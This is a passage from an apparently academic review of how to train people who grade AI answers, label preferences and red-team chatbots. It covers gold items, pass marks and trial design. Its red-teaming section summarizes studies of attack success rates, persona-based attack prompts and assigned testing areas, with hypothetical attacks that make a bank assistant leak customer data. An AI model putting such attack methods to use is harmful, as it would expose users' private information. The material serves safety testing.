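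Batches should be small enough for every rater to finish within the same few days, as Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend. Their results don't prove that this improves accuracy, but it keeps researchers from confusing differences between raters with changes over several weeks. Giving each rater the items in a different random order also helps, because the hard answers then don't come at the end of everyone's day.

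A project can detect severity drift by repeating some gold items after a few weeks and recording whether the new scores are higher or lower. Raters may remember a striking answer, so a similar item is sometimes better, if it is equally hard to score.

One day's gold items are too few to measure one rater's accuracy well. Someone who grades 200 answers a day, 5% of them gold, sees only ten gold items. If the rater's true accuracy is 85%, the standard error of the daily figure is about 11 percentage points, so a score of seven out of ten is no reason to suspect fatigue. Comparing morning and afternoon accuracy is more useful when raters are pooled. A project would need about 460 gold judgments from each half of the day for a fall from 85% in the morning to 80% in the afternoon to be twice its standard error. Twenty raters who each graded five gold items in each half of the day would provide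 that many in about five days.

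## Training red-teamers: examples, instructions and coverage

A rater is given an answer and a standard to judge it by, whereas a red-teamer has to decide where to look for failures without knowing whether there are any. Suppose Ana and Ben each make 100 attempts to get a harmful reply from a bank's support assistant. Ana succeeds 30 times, and all 30 replies reveal details of another customer's account. Ben succeeds 12 times, and the replies he gets include leaked account details, wrong advice about disputing a payment and a cruel answer to a customer in debt. Ana has the higher success rate, but Ben has found more kinds of failure for the bank to fix.

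Training therefore has two aims, a higher success rate and wider coverage. They can conflict, because the easiest way to succeed again is to repeat what just worked. There is very little direct evidence on how to achieve either. The largest experiment on red-teaming instructions used AI models as attackers, and the studies of human red-teamers did not compare training methods. Most of the evidence about teaching comes from students of computer security, and the main warning about examples comes from product design.

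### What hacking exercises teach

People who look for security flaws in software often learn from online exercises. The student breaks into a deliberately faulty program and retrieves a hidden string of text, called a flag, as proof. In *HackEd*, Votipka, Zhang and Mazurek reviewed 31 popular exercises, completed 313 of their challenges and heard from the organizers of 15. They looked for 30 features that learning researchers recommend, and no exercise had all of them.

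Many of the exercises kept extraneous load low, for example by providing tools in a web browser so that students didn't have to install them. Organizers who left such chores in mostly did so for realism. The exercises were much weaker at helping students organize what they learned. Eighteen of the 31 did not clearly group related challenges. Thirty taught students how to use a technique, but only six explained when to use it and five explained why.

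Feedback was also limited, and in 19 exercises students mostly learned only whether they had submitted the right flag. As with a gold label that comes without an explanation, a student who guessed correctly gets the same feedback as one who understood the flaw. Votipka and colleagues recommend asking students why a solution worked, or having them predict the result of an attempt before they make it. Prediction is probably safer for novices, because the result shows them whether they were right, while a wrong explanation may go unnoticed. Votipka and colleagues recorded only whether each feature was present, so their review doesn't show whether any of the features helped students learn.

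Mattei, Pellegrini and colleagues, in *I'm trying to learn... and I'm shooting myself in the foot*, watched 37 beginners attempt 51 such challenges. They had an hour for each and received a hint every ten minutes, starting with the name of the flaw and ending with detailed help. They reached the last step in all the challenges except one, but solved only 41%. They often got stuck in trial and error, entering commands and searching the web without a clear goal. They didn't know which words to search for, and they struggled to apply the useful pages they did find to their own problem.

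A new red-teamer who keeps rewording the same request is in a similar position. Cognitive load theory would predict that they learn little even from an attempt that works. A short list of failure types, each named and plainly described, would at least give novices words for what they are looking for. Regular hints might help too, but everyone in the study received them, so their effect is unknown.

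In *Complex yet attainable?*, Glas, Messmann and Pernul (2024) propose six principles for teaching novices on a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practicing security work. Trainees should take an active part in a realistic setting, work through a series of defined tasks, get information when they need it, compete, and collaborate. The researchers built an exercise on these principles in which students had to detect and stop an attack on a bottling plant. The instructions became less detailed when a task called for skills the students had already practiced, a technique called fading. Students could use hints but lost points for doing so, and they learned immediately why an answer was right or wrong.

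The 89 students who completed the study answered questions about five topics before and after the exercise, which took about an hour. Their average scores rose by at least 18 percentage points on every topic. The study had no untrained group, so some of the gain may come from having already seen similar questions. The effect of fading also can't be separated from that of the other features. Students who worked in teams scored 21.5 out of 24 on the tasks, compared with 16.2 for those who worked alone, but the teams sat in a classroom while the others took part from home.

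The hacking challenges and the bottling plant each contain a problem that someone put there deliberately, and a student who finds it has finished. A red-teamer, however, may find a failure in the first minute and still have most of the system left to examine. Exercises with planted flaws are therefore a reasonable way to teach people to find failures, but they give little practice in deciding where to look next.

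### How an example can narrow the search

*Design fixation* is the tendency to copy features of an example when trying to invent something new. Jansson and Smith (1991), in *Design fixation*, asked student designers for ideas for products such as a bicycle rack for a car, a measuring cup for blind people and a disposable spill-proof coffee cup. Some students also saw a picture of an existing solution, which the researchers had deliberately chosen for its faults, including features that contradicted the brief. These students tended to repeat the solution's features, including its faults, even when the instructions told them to avoid those features.

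Because the copied features made the designs worse, the students probably didn't realize they were copying. Warnings don't seem to help much. In a 1993 experiment, Smith and two other colleagues told some participants that examples restrict creativity and asked them to avoid this, but those participants conformed to the examples as much as people who got no warning. But when Purcell and Gero repeated the experiment with mechanical engineers and industrial designers, only the engineers fixated on the examples.

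None of these people were red-teamers, but their situation is similar enough to be a concern. Raters are trained to reproduce an expert's reasoning on new items, but a red-teamer who reproduces an expert's attack may find nothing the project team doesn't already know. If a trainer shows red-teamers one striking successful attack and then tells them to be creative, they will probably produce many versions of that attack.

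Leaving examples out would also have a downside. Doroudi's web searchers, whose task was also open-ended, improved after reading an expert's full solutions. Along with the words that worked, an expert's record of a red-teaming session can show why the expert chose that part of the system, how they decided that a reply was harmful, and when they gave up and moved on. A trainer could teach those decisions while summarizing or leaving out the attack. This might reduce copying, but the fixation experiments didn't test it, because they gave people finished designs without the designer's reasoning.

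### Five sets of instructions and 22,500 attacks

Red-teamers usually get written instructions, which vary widely. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 using human red-teamers and 190 automated. It found thirteen ways in which the instructions or the surrounding exercise differed. Some exercises only asked people to make the AI behave badly, while others named a single risk and divided it into subcategories. Some defined harm in detail and others didn't define it at all. Red-teamers had between thirty minutes and two weeks.

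The researchers then tested some of these differences on AI attackers. They took five sets of instructions that Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute had given to people. An AI model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (to autonomy, to the body and to the mind) at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. An attacking model generated 100 attacks from each version and tried each attack on five target models, making 22,500 attempts. Because of technical failures, only 20,812 could be analyzed. Another AI model scored each reply from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a successful attack.

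Success rates were higher when the instructions included examples and lower when they defined harm:

| | With | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 0.217 | 0.144 |
| Definitions of harm | 0.151 | 0.187 |

That is about seven more successes per 100 attempts with examples and about four fewer with definitions. Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives a pattern to imitate, while a definition may trigger the safety training that makes a model refuse.

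This is much weaker evidence that examples help than the number of attempts suggests. Each of the original five sets either had examples or definitions or didn't, and the rewriting left this unchanged, so the researchers did not assign either feature at random. The overall success rate was about 0.17, as expected if two of the five sets had examples and three did not (0.4 × 0.217 + 0.6 × 0.144 = 0.173). The same arithmetic suggests that two sets had definitions. The comparison is therefore in effect between two documents and three others, which also differed in tone, rules and suggested topics. Thousands of attempts measure the success of those five documents precisely, but they can't show which of these differences affected it. Repeating the experiment with a more advanced model, first as the attacker and then as the target, gave the same main findings. That makes the findings more likely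 to hold for other models, but it doesn't separate the effect of examples from the effects of the documents' other features.

The result for definitions is particularly unlikely to carry over to people. A human red-teamer has no safety training of that kind and needs a definition to decide whether a reply counts as harmful. Dropping definitions to raise the success rate could easily produce many "failures" that the project's own raters would reject.

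The researchers did control how precisely the instructions named the harm, so those results are better evidence:

| Harm | Broad area only | Narrower area | One specific harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.192 | 0.189 | 0.153 |
| Physical | 0.146 | 0.131 | 0.125 |
| Psychological | 0.207 | 0.160 | 0.227 |

More detailed instructions lowered the success rate for autonomy and physical harm, but the most detailed ones worked best for psychological harm. One reason may be that models have much stronger safeguards against some specific harms than others. These results don't support recommending a single level of detail, even for AI attackers. Medium-length instructions did worst, and the ranking of short and long ones depended on whether the researchers adjusted for other differences.

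The choice of harm changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as the choice of target model (1.31). Feffer and colleagues conclude that when an exercise finds few failures, the result is evidence about its instructions as well as the AI system, and that projects should publish the instructions they gave their red-teamers. This advice also applies to exercises with human red-teamers, whose instructions are often just as hard to find.

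There is a little evidence that ready-made material also helps people. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) cites an earlier finding that templates for writing test prompts improved the performance of non-expert red-teamers. But neither that finding nor the success rate in the 22,500 attempts measures coverage. If the AI attackers with examples succeeded more often by imitating them, they may have found the same few failures repeatedly.

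### Success and variety

An experiment with imagined users shows how success and variety can separate. In *PersonaTeaming* (2026), Deng, Jha and colleagues had an AI model rewrite test prompts from the point of view of a *persona*, a short description of a person. Some personas were experts in a kind of manipulation, and others were ordinary users such as a yoga instructor. The researchers compared them with an existing automated method that used no personas, averaging the results over six target models. They also measured the variety of the prompts' wording, on a scale where a higher score means fewer repeated words:

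| | Success rate | Variety of wording |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 0.153 | 0.592 |
| Most successful fixed expert persona | 0.257 | 0.580 |
| New expert personas generated for the prompts | 0.223 | 0.632 |
| New ordinary-user personas generated for the prompts | 0.160 | 0.670 |

The most successful fixed persona raised the success rate by two-thirds but made the prompts slightly more alike. Changing the persona produced more variety but a smaller increase in success. Ordinary users added the most variety but barely raised the success rate. A project that compared only success rates would have picked the fixed persona and ended up with less varied prompts. The variety score is also only a rough guide to coverage, since ten differently worded prompts can expose the same fault.

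The researchers also watched 11 practitioners who test AI systems professionally. They spent about ten minutes rewriting prompts by hand, ten using a menu of risk categories and attack styles, and thirty writing personas and editing the prompts that the AI produced from them. They valued the AI's suggestions mostly when they were stuck. Several used a suggestion to come up with an idea it didn't contain, and one compared the process to brainstorming. A trainer could likewise offer suggestions as starting points for trainees' own ideas rather than as a list to work through.

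Practitioners who made more edits to the generated prompts had more successful attacks (r = 0.79), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (r = −0.68). Deng and colleagues infer that refining a prompt is more productive than writing another persona. This may be true, but each edit also gave practitioners another chance to succeed, and writing personas left them less time to edit. With 11 people, the estimates are very uncertain. Everybody used the three methods in the same order, so practice and tiredness could have affected the results for the last one.

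Even if the inference is right, it only concerns whether attacks succeed. Persistence helps a red-teamer turn a doubtful reply into a clear failure, while a new persona may lead to a part of the system that nobody has tried. Training should teach red-teamers to do both and to notice which one they are doing.

### Telling people where to look

In *STAR*, a Google DeepMind project from early 2024, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues generated an assignment for each conversation by filling a template with randomly chosen values. A red-teamer might have to test a particular safety rule, push more or less hard, and imitate a particular use, such as searching for information. For rules about hate speech and stereotypes, the assignment also named a demographic group. Red-teamers chose the topic themselves. In all, 225 people produced 8,360 conversations.

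To see what effect the assignments had, the researchers compared up to 4,000 of these conversations with similar numbers from two earlier exercises with more open instructions, one by Anthropic and one at the DEF CON hacker conference. Software sorted the conversations into 20 topics. By the published counts, the three most common topics made up 56% of the STAR conversations, 52% of Anthropic's and 43% of DEF CON's. STAR's conversations were concentrated on the topics its designers had assigned, mainly gender, race and medicine, so they were not spread more evenly across all topics than those from the earlier exercises. Within the assigned demographic groups, conversations were spread fairly evenly except where the project couldn't recruit enough people.

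Assigned tasks gave projects more control over what red-teamers examined, which is useful when a project knows what it wants to examine. But this was a comparison of existing datasets, and the exercises also differed in their participants, models and aims. Measuring the effect of the assignments would require a trial that randomly gave people open or assigned tasks on the same system.

The researchers also counted conversations that real users had flagged because a model behaved badly. About 30% of these involved advice and recommendations, compared with 1% of the STAR conversations and less than 1% of those from either earlier exercise. An exercise can therefore cover its plan evenly and still miss a large part of what goes wrong in ordinary use. A red team needn't match users' complaints exactly, though, because users may flag an answer for being useless rather than harmful.

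Assignments also add to cognitive load. Weidinger and colleagues gave each assignment at most five parts and limited the demographic group to a combination of race and gender, because longer combinations would have been hard to keep in mind. They thought specialists might find the assignments confining, and suggested offering the assignments to them as inspiration instead. This fits the expertise reversal seen in other learners.

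The project also tested whether it helps to use red-teamers and judges who belong to the group under attack. Red-teamers' success rates did not differ significantly by whether they belonged to the group, but judges from the group were more likely to think the model had broken the rule. They thought so in 45% of cases. The paper gives the figure for other judges as 30% in one place and 39% in another, and the separate results for hate speech and stereotypes fit the higher figure better. The difference was clear for hate speech (50% against 41%) but not for stereotypes, so a project testing for hate speech has good reason to recruit judges from the groups concerned. Training other judges to agree with them would be a poor substitute if, as Coyne's evidence account suggests, members of those groups can see something that others miss.

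Judges in *STAR* also disagreed because the instructions left questions open, such as whether a fictional story containing a stereotype breaks the rule. Red-teamers also have to judge whether a reply breaks the rule each time they decide whether to stop or continue, so their grading lessons should include worked examples of borderline replies.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's red team chooses which areas to assign. It recommends starting from the harm a product could do and working backward to the ways it might happen, instead of starting with a favorite attack. The same model poses very different risks as a creative writing assistant and as a tool that summarizes patient records. For the bank's assistant, a trainer could ask new red-teamers to list the customers a bad reply might hurt before they type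 anything.

Some of those customers will have no bad intentions. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that most research assumes a deliberate attacker, although a harmful answer to an innocent question is probably worse than one given to an attacker. They tested how chatbots respond to people who are grieving or thinking about self-harm. They were also working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines that describe the scenario, give examples of acceptable and risky replies, and list the possible harms by severity. The guidelines resemble a rubric with worked examples, and they show red-teamers how to recognize a failure, but not how to cause one.

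The team uses software to try many more variations than people could, and to estimate how often a failure recurs. People still decide which risks come first, recognize new kinds of harm and judge replies in specialized fields or unfamiliar cultures. The team learned this from experience and did not test it against other ways of working. But it suggests that training should spend less time on writing large numbers of prompts, which software does well, and more on choosing what to test and judging the results.

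### Varied examples, assigned areas and early fading

No experiment has shown how to train human red-teamers for coverage, so what follows is inferred from the evidence on fixation, the assignments in *STAR* and research on other learners.

If people copy what they see, a course should avoid relying on one memorable example. A trainer preparing people to test the bank's assistant could show three or four short case records that differ in the customer, the harm and how the expert found the problem. One might concern privacy, another a wrong deadline for disputing a payment, and another an insensitive reply to somebody in debt. In at least one, the expert should find nothing and move on, since red-teamers have to learn when to stop. Trainees could list the areas they would test before seeing any of the records. This would preserve their own ideas, and the trainer could compare the list with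 what they later test to see whether the examples had narrowed their search.

Variety in examples may not be enough, because people might simply copy three things instead of one. Assigned areas deal with the problem more directly. Suppose an attempt in any area has a 5% chance of exposing a fault, and that attempts are independent. The chance of finding at least one fault in *n* attempts is

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

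Extra attempts add little once an area is well tested. For example, sixty attempts in one area give a 95% chance of finding something. If the red-teamer moves ten of them to an untested area, the chance in the original area falls only to 92%, while the chance in the new area rises from 0 to 40%.

Real attempts aren't independent, because red-teamers learn from each reply. This is a reason to avoid dividing the work too finely and to leave some time unassigned. Red-teamers who have to change areas after every conversation can't follow up a promising reply, so one area for each morning or afternoon may work better than a new one every few minutes. A list of areas also reflects what its designers thought of and can leave things out, as *STAR* includes almost no ordinary advice. If a fifth of the time were free, red-teamers could pursue odd replies that fit no category, and the project could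 add new areas as they found them.

Fading should probably start earlier for red-teamers than for raters. Raters can learn more about the standard from each new scored example, but red-teamers may copy the attacks they are shown, so further examples are likely to become less useful to them sooner. After one or two complete case records, the trainer could supply the area and the possible harm but leave the approach to the trainee. In the next exercise the trainee would get only the area, and in the one after that would choose an area from a map of what the group had already tested. The trainer would need to watch for the aimless trial and error that Mattei and colleagues saw among beginners, and bring back a hint when it appeared.

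Help with grading should last longer than help with finding attacks, because a trainee may be ready to search alone but still mistake a blunt reply for a harmful one. A trainer who treats the two skills separately could remove the attack examples early and keep the scored replies.

Feedback also has to cover both aims. If trainees see only a count of their successes, they have good reason to repeat the easiest one. Ana's 30 replies would put her at the top of a scoreboard, and Ben might start copying her. A trainer could instead count each distinct fault once and show which areas still have few attempts. Project staff would have to decide beforehand when two replies show the same fault, or red-teamers could raise their scores by splitting one fault into several.

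### Preparing people for distressing material

Red-teamers often have to ask for disturbing content, read it and judge how bad it is. People who review automated attacks can be exposed to it too. No human red-teamers took part in the 22,500 attempts, but Feffer and colleagues read stories of murder, abuse and self-harm when they reviewed the results. They argue that people who check automated attacks need the same care as those who write attacks by hand.

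Existing projects have taken some sensible precautions. At the start of the persona study, Deng and colleagues told participants that they might see distressing content and could pause or stop at any time. *STAR* gave people rest and ways to opt out during the task, and paid them for their time so that they had no incentive to rush. Bullwinkel and colleagues call for mental health support and procedures that let red-teamers disengage. None of these projects reports whether its precautions reduced distress.

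A warning is most useful before people accept the work, when they can still turn it down without explaining themselves. It should plainly describe the kinds of content they may see and how often. Practice can then begin with mild faults, such as an assistant that gives the wrong opening hours, so that people learn the tools and the reporting form before they see anything severe. Trainers could also have everyone skip one practice item, because people who have used the skip button and seen that it doesn't affect their pay may be more willing to use it when they need it. These steps are inexpensive, but they too are untested.

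Case records don't need to reproduce harmful text in full, because a summary is enough to teach why an expert looked where they did. People who will judge severe replies eventually have to see some, and a trainer could introduce those in short sessions with someone available to talk to afterward.

Personas may offer some protection. In the persona study, practitioners were more reluctant to escalate harmful content when they wrote as themselves than when they wrote about an invented person. One said writing "I" felt too close. But invented people can be stereotypes, and one practitioner thought most of the generated prompts read like an outsider's idea of a group. A red-teamer could use an invented person for the most disturbing areas and draw on personal experience elsewhere.

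Matching judges to the group under attack made the judgments in *STAR* more sensitive, but it also means asking people to read abuse aimed at their own group. Ren and colleagues, who interviewed 17 people doing red-teaming or related work in China, found that vulnerable red-teamers were often marginalized. They also cite research in which workers from minority groups did a disproportionate share of the work to make AI responsible, and often suffered strain and burnout as a result. A project that needs these judges should recruit enough of them to limit how much abuse each one reads.

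Opting out can also reduce coverage. If several people decline to test for self-harm, the project may end with few attempts in that area, and its leads may mistake the lack of reported failures for safety. The leads should record which areas people decline, without asking for reasons, and offer the work to willing specialists. If nobody takes it on, the final report should list the area as untested.

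## An onboarding programme worked through, and how to test it

Nobody has tested a complete training program for evaluators, so a project has to build one from parts. Suppose a project needs 30 people to grade a chatbot's answers to questions about public notices, using the three criteria from the swimming pool item: Completeness, Support and Clarity. A reasonable program has six steps:

| Step | What graders do | Evidence for the step |
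|---|---|---|
| Pretest | Score ten answers without help | Carried over from students |
| Worked examples | Read an expert's grading, then grade a similar answer | Carried over from students and crowd workers |
| Completion problems | Fill in missing scores and reasons | Carried over from students |
| Independent practice | Grade alone, then see the expert's score and reason | Carried over from appraisers |
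| Qualification test | Grade 20 new answers without feedback | Carried over from markers of school tests |
| Live work | Grade real answers with gold items mixed in | Partly tested on evaluators |

The number of items in each step and the scores for moving on are all untested.

### From pretest to live work

Each person gives ten scores on each criterion in the pretest. Anyone who matches the experts on at least nine of the ten takes a shorter route for that criterion, with two borderline examples followed by independent practice. Someone guessing among three possible scores has almost no chance of getting nine right, while someone who is right 90% of the time has a 74% chance. Putting a person on the wrong route does little harm, because a good grader on the longer route loses perhaps an hour, and a weak one on the shorter route still has to pass the qualification test.

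The shorter route keeps the borderline examples because experienced people may still need them. *Fostering clinical reasoning in physiotherapy* cites research in which both novices and advanced learners benefited from examples of clinical cases. Nievelstein's novice and advanced law students likewise benefited from examples of legal cases.

Everyone else reads a worked example and immediately grades a similar answer. According to *Developing Problem-Solving Expertise for Word Problems*, pairs that begin with the example have worked better for students than pairs that begin with the problem. For tasks with more than one acceptable solution, *Example-based learning* recommends that examples include the principles behind an expert's decision as well as the strategy. For Support, the principle might be that a user could act on a false promise. The strategy is to check the answer against the notice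 one claim at a time and mark any claim that has no match.

In the completion problems, graders supply a missing score and choose the reason from a list of four. They move on from each criterion after two fully correct responses in a row, and see a full example again after two wrong responses in a row. Someone guessing has a 1 in 12 chance of getting both the score and the reason right, and a 1 in 144 chance of doing so twice running. Over ten attempts, the chance of at least one such run rises to about 6%, so passing this stage can't replace a final test.

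Independent practice comes in blocks of ten answers. After each mistake, graders write a sentence on how the expert's approach differed from theirs, as Doroudi and colleagues suggested. They move on when, for every criterion, they have matched the expert's score on at least eight of the last ten answers. *Deep learning can be used to train naïve, nonprofessional observers to detect* used a similar rule to teach people without medical training to find certain cancers in mammograms. Those trainees did as many blocks with feedback as they needed to reach a set standard, and took tests without feedback before and after. A grader who hasn't reached the standard after four blocks should talk to one of the designers, because the rubric may be at fault.

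The qualification test uses answers that did not appear in training. Some projects also check people's reasoning at this point. *ORCA* (2026), a benchmark for translating data-science code, required its annotators to explain their test translations, and senior reviewers checked a sample.

In live work, one answer in ten could be a gold item at first, and one in twenty once a grader's results are steady. These rates come from two case studies in the Educational Testing Service's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021). The lower rate was for an experienced group that scored every day, and the higher one was for a group that scored only once a year. Sessions and batches can follow the limits suggested by fatigue research.

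### Choosing and writing the examples

A set of examples should show what each score looks like. Suppose a library's notice reads: "Interlibrary loans cost £3 and usually arrive within two weeks." A user asks how much a loan costs and how long it takes. An expert might grade four possible answers for Support like this:

| Kind of case | Chatbot's answer | Score | Expert's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
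| Ordinary | "It costs £3 and usually arrives within two weeks." | 2 | Both claims match the notice. |
| Minor fault | "It costs £3 and usually arrives within two weeks. These loans are very popular." | 1 | Nothing in the notice supports the last claim, but nobody would act on it. |
| Borderline | "It costs £3 and will arrive within two weeks." | 0 | The answer drops the word "usually". Someone with a deadline might rely on the promise. |
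| Serious fault | "It's free and usually arrives within two weeks." | 0 | The price in the notice is £3. |

Graders' training needs to include acceptable answers as well as faulty ones. In *Surgical and Radiology Trainees' Proficiency in Reading Mammograms*, surgical trainees found cancers about as well as radiology trainees but wrongly suspected cancer in more healthy patients. The researchers think this was because surgeons see fewer normal mammograms. Graders who have studied only bad answers could similarly suspect faults in good ones.

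ETS recommends that several experts agree on the score for each example, and that the set include different styles at every score as well as unusual responses. For example, a chatbot might answer the library question by asking which branch the user visits. That reply makes no claims to check, so graders need to know whether to score it or pass it to someone senior. The experts might disagree about the borderline answer in the table, since a few days' delay often doesn't matter. If they can't agree on a score, the answer is useful for discussion but not as a gold item.

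Some gold items are found to be borderline only after raters have scored them. In one of the ETS case studies, staff reviewed any item scored from 0 to 2 on which fewer than 70% of raters gave the accepted score. If the accepted score was wrong, they replaced the item. If the score was right but the response was too close to the boundary between two scores, they could add a written reason and use the response for training.

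A project could also give two examples of each fault, one with little effect on quality and one with a large effect, as *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (2025) did in its handbook for people who judged AI summaries of meetings. This is current practice but not a tested method.

Examples of bad grading belong late in the course. In *The influence of the order and congruency of correct and erroneous worked examples*, Wesenberg, Krieglstein and colleagues (2022) taught 83 university students mental arithmetic using correct and erroneous solutions. The order made no direct difference to learning. Students who saw the correct solutions first reported less mental load, and lower load was associated with better performance, but those who saw the errors first judged their own learning more accurately. In most of the earlier studies reviewed in the paper, a mixture taught more than correct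 examples alone, although in some, people who knew little did better without the errors. A trainer could therefore wait until graders have seen several correct gradings of Support. The next example could show the borderline library answer with a mistaken grade of 2, given "because the numbers are right", beside the expert's 0.

The designers' habits can also get into the examples. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 language benchmarks for which crowd workers had written questions after reading samples. On average, 73% of a benchmark's samples shared a single word pattern, and about 61% of the workers' questions used it too. In two of the datasets, workers who saw no samples used the pattern much less, which is good evidence that the others had picked it up from the instructions. Longer lists of samples did not reliably prevent this.

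Graders don't write questions, but they could pick up similar habits. If every unsupported claim in a course comes in the last sentence of an answer, they may stop checking the middle. A simple check is to show the chatbot's answers, without the notices, to a colleague who didn't help write the course. If the colleague can guess the Support scores much better than chance, the answers contain a clue such as length or tone. This check is untested, and so is having an outsider review the set, but both are inexpensive.

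How often each answer is correct in the training items also matters. Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010), in *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*, randomly assigned 255 online workers to one of five sets of training items. The workers judged whether products matched a shopper's search, a task close to output grading. The right answer was "not matching" for 83% of the test items.

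| | Training close to the real mix | Training with an even mix |
|---|---|---|
| Training items that were "not matching" | 84% | 47% |
| Average accuracy of individual workers | 79.0% | 74.9% |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 85.0% | 87.7% |

Training on the realistic mix seems to have taught workers to favor the common answer. This raised their individual accuracy, but they then tended to make the same mistakes, which a vote can't correct. Even 79% was worse than they would have done by answering "not matching" every time. The difference between the votes is small, and Le and colleagues don't report whether chance could explain it. But a skewed quiz also lets workers score well by always giving the common answer. A worker who always answered "not matching" would get 84% on the realistic set and only 47% on the even one. Practice and qualification items should therefore include each score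 about equally often, and the trainer should tell graders that real work will be less balanced.

### What a pass mark lets through

A pass mark of 80%, like MENLO's, sounds strict, but its effect depends on the number of items. Suppose a test has ten gold items with two possible answers each, and the pass mark is eight. If a rater's true accuracy is *p*, the chance of passing is

45p⁸(1 − p)² + 10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰.

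Someone who guesses (p = 0.5) passes 56 times in 1,024, or about 5% of the time. Someone who is right 80% of the time passes about 68% of the time, so the test would turn away nearly a third of these fairly good raters. Other tests give different results:

| Items | Pass mark | Guesser passes | Rater who is 60% accurate passes | Rater who is 80% accurate passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 5% | 17% | 68% |
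| 10 | 7 | 17% | 38% | 88% |
| 20 | 16 | 0.6% | 5% | 63% |
| 20 | 14 | 6% | 25% | 91% |
| 40 | 28 | 0.8% | 13% | 96% |

Lowering the pass mark from eight to seven saves most of the good raters but admits three times as many guessers. Doubling the items while keeping the mark at 80% excludes the guessers but doesn't help the good raters. Their true accuracy is exactly at the mark, so they would pass only a little more than half the time however long the test was. A project should first decide which raters it wants to accept and which to reject, then put the mark between them and add items until the test makes few enough mistakes of both kinds.

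Very short tests are much less reliable. A quiz with three two-way questions and no mistakes allowed would pass 12.5% of guessers and fail 49% of raters who are right 80% of the time. *Help Me Write a Story* (Rashkin, Clark and colleagues, 2025) used a quiz on only three stories to choose people to grade AI feedback on short stories, but each story had several questions.

Second attempts are common, according to ETS. With ten new items and a pass mark of eight, a second attempt raises the good rater's chance of passing to 90% and the guesser's to 11%. The second attempt needs new items because repeating the old ones would partly test memory.

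The test for the 30 graders could have 20 answers and a pass mark of 14 on each of the three criteria. Each criterion has three possible scores, so graders are less likely to pass by guessing than in the table. But a grader who is 80% accurate on every criterion has only about a 76% chance (0.91³) of passing all three, if the results are independent. A second attempt raises that to 94%.

The project should also find out whether the test predicts later accuracy, which is difficult if everyone who fails leaves. ETS suggests a special study in which people who failed the test also grade under normal conditions. The project could have a few of them grade for a day on full pay, and use their scores only for the study.

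### Changes for preference labelers

Preference labelers can follow the same six steps with pairs of answers, as long as the designers are entitled to decide which answer is better. This requires gold pairs that look like ordinary work and have a nearly certain answer. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend using between a few tens and a hundred. They found candidates by taking the pairs on which a reward model was most confident. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model agreed with people on more than 90% of the pairs in its most confident tenth.

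They also tested gold pairs on 90 annotators. Some saw realistic pairs and others saw obvious checks, such as an instruction to select the first option. Annotators who answered all the realistic pairs correctly were much more accurate on other pairs than those who missed any. The obvious checks were less good at separating accurate from inaccurate annotators. Using realistic gold pairs is one of the few choices in the programme that has been tested on people who judge AI output. But reward models can have their own biases, so experts should review the candidates and include some pairs in which the shorter answer is better.

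On many pairs, careful people simply prefer different answers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, calculated how many labels an expert would have to check to tell a careful annotator from a careless one. For three of four datasets, the answer was at least 100 to 500 per annotator. They propose showing some pairs twice instead and counting how often the annotator repeats the same choice. If an annotator is careful on a share *η* of pairs and guesses on the rest, the chance of a repeat is

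½ + η(1 − δ)/2,

where *δ*/2 is the chance that a careful annotator changes their mind. If *δ* is 0.1, someone who is always careful repeats 95% of their choices, someone who is careful on 80% of pairs repeats 86%, and someone who always guesses repeats 50%.

Repeating pairs doesn't require a right answer, but it works only if careless annotators choose at random. An annotator who always picks the first answer would look perfectly consistent. Reversing the order the second time would catch this, but it wouldn't catch someone who always picks the longer answer. A project therefore needs both repeated pairs and a few gold ones.

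### Changes for red-teamers

Red-teamers need the same practice in grading, but trainers should withdraw example attacks sooner because copying them can reduce coverage. Parmar and colleagues studied workers who wrote prompts after reading examples, which is closer to red-teaming than to grading. They recommend keeping a varied pool of examples and showing each person a different random selection. A trainer could do the same with case records, so that people who copy them at least copy different ones. The trainer could also look for repeated wording in the first week's attacks and compare it with the records.

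The qualification test has to change too. A project could plant ten faults across five areas of a test version of its chatbot, then record how many different faults a trainee finds and how many areas they try. In a separate test, trainees would grade 20 replies. Neither test has been tried, and planted faults may be easier to find than real ones. Rejecting trainees on the fault-finding test alone would be a mistake until the project has compared scores on it with what people find later.

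### The missing experiment

To test the program, researchers would have to compare it with the preparation projects usually give. Everyone would read the same guidelines and take the pretest. The researchers would then pair people with similar pretest scores and randomly assign one of each pair to the full program. The other would spend the same amount of time, for the same pay, watching a recorded walkthrough and taking practice quizzes that showed only the correct scores. During the trial, nobody would take the shorter route or have to leave for failing the qualification test, because either would make the trial measure selection as well as training.

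Afterward, everyone would judge 20 new answers, half of them faulty, by deciding whether the notice supported every claim. The researchers would draw each person's 20 at random from a pool of about 200, so that the result didn't depend on a few odd items. Some answers would contain kinds of fault that neither group had seen, and the researchers would report the results for those separately. They would report both how many faults people caught and how many good answers they rejected, because training could make people more suspicious without making them more accurate. Two weeks later, everyone would judge another 20 to show whether any gain had lasted.

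Suppose usual preparation produces 70% accuracy and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 75%, with the usual 5% risk of a false positive. The number of independent judgments needed in each group is

(1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250.

But 20 judgments by the same person aren't independent, since a careless rater will tend to get many of them wrong. If the correlation between one rater's judgments is 0.05, the number of judgments needed grows by a factor of 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95. Each group then needs about 2,430 judgments, or about 122 raters. Giving each rater 40 items instead of 20 would reduce this only to about 92 raters, and no number of items could bring it below 62. Recruiting more raters is therefore more useful than giving each one more items.

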